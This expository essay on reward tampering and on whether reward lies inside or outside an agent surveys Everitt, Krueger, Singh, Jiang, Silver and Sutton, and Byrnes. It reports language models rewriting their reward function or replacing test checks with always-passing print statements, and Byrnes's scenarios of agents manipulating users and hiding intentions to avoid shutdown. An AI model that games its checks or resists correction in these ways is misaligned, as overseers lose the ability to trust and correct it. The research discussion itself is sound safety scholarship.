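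Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) formalize this argument in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward tampering means improperly influencing the process that produces the reward, rather than finding a loophole in a reward that stays intact. They say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward.

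In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function at first pays for rocks instead. It is corrected if the agent passes a user, and the agent can also flip the payment for either object by standing on a special tile. Three kinds of agent behave differently:

- A standard agent maximises all the reward it will receive, however that reward comes about. It makes both payments positive and collects rocks and diamonds.
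- An agent may judge the future by its current reward function while foreseeing that a changed function would change its later actions. It avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
- An agent may judge the future by its current reward function and plan as if it would always follow that function. It neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no instrumental goal to influence that function, as long as the function doesn't affect the world and its rewards depend only on the state of the world. A policy-gradient update with $\phi$ held constant resembles this agent. The agent could still change its reward function by accident, and the proof doesn't apply to tampering with the function's inputs, such as covering a camera.

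The protection comes from when the reward model is updated, not from the update formula. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the reward model updates every 100. The return for an early action then includes rewards from later versions of $\phi$. REINFORCE credits the action with the whole return, so it will reinforce actions that lead the reward model to give higher rewards. The reply holds for systems that update the reward model between episodes, and it weakens as episodes grow longer or learning becomes continuous.

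### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners that look only at immediate results can still learn to change their own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it, and *revealed* if the algorithm does.

One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe.

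| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating at the current step. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount rate of zero, only the current reward counts, so the agent should defect.

REINFORCE did defect, which supports the reply. But when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still used a discount rate of zero. This common way to tune learning trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The selection step compares results after several moves, and by then learners that happen to cooperate have better results. In a similar test with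 ordinary prediction, learners trained with gradient descent did not make future data easier to predict, but those trained with population-based training often did.

Population-based training sometimes favoured cooperation even when it compared learners after every move, so selection over a longer period isn't the only cause. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation is correlated with good rewards. The same problem occurred in Q-learning, which doesn't use a population. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because it mostly received the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) and for defecting after defecting (−0.5). Everitt and colleagues mention Q-learning as a method that may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function. Their setting is different, but the failure here shows that a discount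 rate of zero is not enough to prevent cooperation when the agent can't observe the state it has created.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its readers' interests and affected which readers came back. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, and its readers changed faster. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This brought behaviour in both simple tests close to normal, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

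For IRRL, this means the way developers choose among training runs matters. Suppose they train 20 policies, each with its own reward model, and keep the one with the highest internal reward. That choice favours a policy whose data happened to make its reward model give high rewards, even if no single training update favoured that outcome. Choosing by an outside test of performance removes this particular bias.

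### Tampering that pays at once

The reply about ordinary updates applies only to steering whose benefit comes after the episode, because the return includes any benefit that tampering brings within the same episode.

In a later experiment with language models by Denison and colleagues (2024), models trained on a series of tasks with increasingly exploitable rewards sometimes rewrote their own reward function in a new setting, without any training to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that this happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but that neither retraining against the earlier exploits nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The review treats the evidence as positive but weak, because such a series of tasks may not arise naturally. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this more directly by giving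 a language model write access to the code that checked its programs. During reinforcement learning, the model replaced the checks with print statements that always passed.

Both experiments gave the model access that policies in most IRRL systems don't have. A policy that moves a glimpse across an image, for example, can affect the classifier's weights only through the data it collects. An agent that works on a computer may be able to edit the files that hold its reward model unless access controls prevent it.

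A policy can make its reward model less accurate even without an incentive to influence it, as happened with the self-rewarding models that collapsed. In digit reading, new labels correct the classifier using an answer that the policy can't change, but a majority vote isn't checked against any such answer.

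## Should reward be placed inside or outside the agent?

By textbook convention, reward comes from the agent's environment. This convention is hard to apply to models that vote on their own answers or grade their own work. Some researchers reject it, and others think it hardly matters. The dispute is partly about what "agent" means.

### The case for outside

Sutton and Barto's reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

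1. Whatever the agent can't change at will belongs to its environment.
2. The agent can't change its reward at will.
3. Therefore the reward belongs to the environment.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to attack a premise. The premise that reward is beyond the agent's control looks doubtful in IRRL, because the policy supplies the data that the reward model trains on, but refuting it would require showing that the policy has arbitrary control, meaning that it could obtain any reward regardless of the facts. Supplying data shows only influence, which agents also have over their environments. The can-collecting robot changes the office whenever it removes a can, but that doesn't make the office part of the robot.

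A policy that reads digits can delay or distort its discriminator's learning, but it can't control the labels, which come from the images. If the policy looks only at the blank corner of each image, it chooses all of the discriminator's training inputs, but its reward still settles at zero because the corner contains no information about the digit.

The premise also holds in skill discovery, although the policy has more influence there because it determines which room skill 5 should end in. If the policy behaved identically for all 128 skill numbers, no discriminator could do better than chance, so the policy couldn't earn the full 7 bits.

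In some of the language-model methods, the agent can set its own reward. A policy trained on majority votes could answer "12" to every question and always receive the full reward. A model that grades its own summaries can give any summary the top grade, and self-certainty is computed from the policy's output probabilities. By Sutton and Barto's test, these rewards fall inside the agent. They kept reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and a reward that the agent can set freely doesn't define one. For the same reason, one would expect the collapses seen in self-rewarding training.

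The rule that anything an agent can't change at will belongs to its environment is too broad. Applied strictly, it would put most of a learning program in the environment. An actor–critic program, for example, can't set its step size or value estimates at will, yet both are usually considered parts of the agent. The rule works better as a test of whether a reward sets a real task than as a way to sort a program's components.

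### A reward to suit the learner

In 2010, Singh and colleagues argued that splitting the environment into external and internal parts, as the 2004 diagram did, doesn't materially change the theory and only makes it less abstract and harder to misread. All of an animal's reward signals come from inside it, so we can't distinguish curiosity from hunger by where their reward signals come from.

They asked instead which reward function would serve a given learner best. Let $A$ be the learner, including its algorithm and all its limitations, and let $\mathcal{R}_A$ be the set of reward functions it could use. An environment $E$ comes from some distribution $P$. The learner lives out its life there with reward function $r$, which produces a history $h$, and a separate measure $F(h)$ scores that history. In biology $F$ would be reproductive success, and in engineering it would be whatever the designer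 cares about. The optimal reward function is

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right].$$

The formula describes one search inside another. During its life, the learner searches for behaviour that earns reward. Evolution or the designer searches for the reward function whose learners end up with the highest $F$. One candidate rewards the learner with $F$ as it accrues, so the best reward function can't do worse than that one, and it can do better when the learner is limited.

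In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can detect it only from there. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. $F$ is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans carefully, but its learned model treats the current observation as the whole state, so it can't take into account that it has just checked a corridor and found nothing.

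The candidate reward functions combine a payment for eating with a payment for doing something it hasn't done lately:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took this action in this place. Repeating an action it last took two steps ago gives a reward of 0.5 before weighting, and repeating one it last took 50 steps ago gives 0.98.

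| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not-recent actions | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best reward function gives almost seven times as much weight to variety as to eating, and the bird that used it found a worm about every 24 steps. That bird's model was just as wrong, but the reward for variety kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor.

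An extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged wouldn't have helped, because the bird got stuck by following the policy its planner had computed as best. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. A learner with unlimited time and a full view of its surroundings wouldn't need them.

This result doesn't clearly favor placing reward inside or outside the agent. The mathematics works wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, but the best reward can't be derived from the task alone. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would need a different reward. The reward for variety also depends on a record of the bird's own past actions, which is part of its internal environment.

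IRRL only loosely resembles this framework. Training the discriminator lowers its log loss without measuring $F$. Li and colleagues came closer to the framework when they chose the linear formula by comparing formulas in experiments, which amounts to a small manual search over $\mathcal{R}_A$.

### When the line changes the theory

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the optimal value function, even if it makes little difference otherwise. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a program that plays a video game from a shrunken copy of the screen. The shrinking could count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the program runs identically either way. But the optimal value function is generally different, because it is defined on full screens if the agent does the shrinking and on shrunken screens if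 the environment does.

An example shows how this affects mathematical guarantees. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and the only possible action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's network can't distinguish them and predicts 0.5 for both.

Suppose the line goes before the step that erases the difference. The true values are then 1 and 0, the network can't represent them, and its mean squared error is 0.25. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least

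$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5,$$

which is worthless, since no reward is below 0. If the line goes after that step, there is a single situation whose reward is a coin flip. Its true value is 0.5, the network is exactly right, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner gets 0.5 in both cases, because it has only one action. Jiang responds by working out guarantees that hold wherever the line goes.

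Jiang's boundary between agent and environment concerns how observations are processed, but a similar problem arises when the reward model changes during training. In the digit example, the discriminator's response to the left edge is initially backwards and later corrected, so the value of looking at that edge is well defined only if the discriminator's parameters $\phi$ count as part of the state. Whether they do determines what counts as optimal, and therefore which theorems apply, but REINFORCE makes the same updates either way.

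### The case for inside

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg takes the opposite side from the textbook. On his view, the world supplies events and the agent evaluates them. The reasoning can be filled in as follows:

1. The world contains events, such as a taste, a sound or a checkmate, and an event isn't a number that measures how good it is.
2. The same event can be good for one agent and bad or indifferent for another.
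3. So something other than the event turns it into a reward, and that something belongs to the agent.

Even when a game shows its score on the screen, someone has to decide that the score counts as reward and whether higher is better. A camera pointed at the scoreboard records only shapes, and a high score is good in some games but bad in golf. Sutton made a similar point in the interview *Richard Sutton*, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a general agent's reward function would be. "The reward function is arbitrary," he answered, giving the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He added that there should also be a component for coming to understand one's environment.

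The premises are hard to deny, and Singh and colleagues would accept them for animals. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "agent" means. If the agent is the whole squirrel, the evaluation happens inside it. If the agent is the part of the squirrel that learns from reward, as Barto uses the word, the evaluation could happen elsewhere in the squirrel's brain and still be outside the agent. To that extent, Goldberg and the textbook don't contradict each other.

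The difference in emphasis still matters. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field concentrates on modelling environments and neglects agents. A diagram in which reward arrives from the environment makes it easy to forget that somebody had to build the evaluator, and that it may be wrong, as it is in the child who hears praise as criticism. But the child is mistaken only because there is a fact about what the parents meant, so evaluation can't be entirely up to the agent.

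### Grounded signals and a learned mixture

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. They object to training on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer without seeing what it leads to, because the agent then can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it instead of judging it from the recipe.

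Many signals in the world can be measured, but no single one matches what a user wants in every situation. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or return exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton would use the user's satisfaction to fine-tune the network while the agent is learning.

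They describe this as optimisation on two levels. The agent maximises the network's output at the lower level, and the network changes at the upper level so that the resulting behaviour pleases the user. In a footnote, they add that one could treat the user's feedback as the overall reward and the network's output as an intrinsic reward built to serve it. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, the feedback is then $F$ and the network's output is $r$.

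The proposal would also meet all three conditions for IRRL, since the reward network is learned, depends on what the agent does and keeps training alongside it. Only the signals are grounded, because a heart monitor cannot measure how much an hour of sleep counts against a thousand steps. The user has to supply those weights through the network. Advocates of outside reward therefore end up with a learned evaluator, as Goldberg's argument would suggest.

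Silver has since cofounded Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes it as a startup valued at $5 billion that aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

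### Byrnes's objections

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but thinks this plan for its rewards would fail. Byrnes, who works on how to give such agents safe motivations, says nobody has a good method yet.

One objection is that grounding the reward in a measurement doesn't help if the agent can produce the measurement without the thing it is supposed to measure. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also raise the user's sleep score by drugging them, or their mark on a Spanish exam by bribing the examiner.

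Another objection is that a learned mixture of rewards may have no safe weights. Byrnes imagines a network that chooses weights for 100 real-world signals, and calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every choice of weights would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them is useless. Using the user's feedback as the reward doesn't solve this problem, because the agent could then get more reward by coercing or manipulating the user.

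Silver and Sutton say that people can often correct a bad reward step by step, for example when an agent running a factory starts to make too many paperclips, though they offer no guarantee. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail when an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. The agent might then hide its intentions until nobody can switch it off.

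He also points out that people sometimes edit their own reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, because their long-term plan to stay sober outweighs the pleasure they expect from drinking. Most people would call that wise, but a programmer who relied on a fixed reward function would be alarmed if an agent could do the same.

Silver had conceded part of this in advance. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and called for an enormous amount of research. Readers of the essay offered further replies:

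- One sketched what a sympathiser of Silver might answer: the plan is incomplete, but researchers will be able to improve it before AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes responded that nobody can know the problem is soluble until somebody solves it.
- Another suggested that agents which cheat on their rewards will never become very capable, so developers will have to solve the problem to make progress at all. Byrnes disagreed. A person could hold a reward button and press it only after the money is in the bank, which would produce useful and profitable agents until one of them was able to seize the button.
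- A third argued that human feedback would deal with the tracker examples, because early in training an agent couldn't coerce anyone without being penalised for it. Byrnes answered that a strong learner goes on exploring. A chess program that learns early on to protect its queen can still discover queen sacrifices later.

Byrnes's case depends on the claim that every mixture of signals is dangerous if the agent is capable enough. He supports this claim with examples and an open challenge to write down a reward function he can't exploit, but he doesn't prove it. The experiments with language models partly support each side. Cooper's retrained reward model prevented a collapse that a fixed one allowed, as Silver and Sutton would hope. But its labels came from a rule-based checker that the policy couldn't alter, whereas a language model with write access to its checker replaced the tests with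 ones that always passed.

The disagreement therefore depends on Sutton and Barto's premise that the agent can't change its reward at will. A user who complains about being woken for a 2 a.m. walk is part of the environment, and the agent can only influence what that user reports. If the agent could dictate those reports, it would have arbitrary control of its reward, and by the textbook's test the reward would then be inside the agent, even though the reward code hadn't changed.

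### Moving the module without changing the code

A diagram of the digit reader could put the discriminator and the reward formula in the box marked "environment" or in the box marked "agent". Both diagrams describe the same program. Given the same images and random numbers, it takes the same glimpses, computes the same rewards and ends up with the same policy, so no experiment on the program could show which diagram is right.

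Real reward modules differ in important ways that the distinction between agent and environment doesn't capture. The table compares five arrangements by who trains the module, what the policy can alter, and what the reward is checked against.

| Reward module | Who trains it | What the policy can alter | What it is checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | A program that has the labels | Which glimpses it learns from | The digit in the image |
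| Skill discriminator | A program that drew the skill numbers | Which behaviour goes with each number | The number drawn before the episode |
| Frozen preference model | Developers, before the policy trains | Nothing in the module | Earlier human comparisons |
| Majority vote | Nobody separately; it changes with the policy | The votes themselves | Nothing outside the model |
| Silver and Sutton's network | Users, through feedback | The signals, and perhaps the feedback | The user's satisfaction |

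An engineer could test each difference without changing the diagram. To change what the reward is checked against, she could train the digit classifier on its own most common answer for each image instead of the true label. The network and reward formula would stay the same, but the classifier could settle on calling every 8 a 3, and later images would not correct the error. To change who trains the reward, she could freeze the classifier halfway through training. The policy's reward function would then stop changing, but its mistakes would be permanent.

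Changing who can alter the reward module may have no effect at first. Suppose an engineer moves the reward code from a separate server to the computer that the agent operates, and lets the agent edit it. Every reward stays the same until the agent changes the code, so the agent's permission to edit the code matters more than whether the engineer's diagram shows the module inside or outside the agent.
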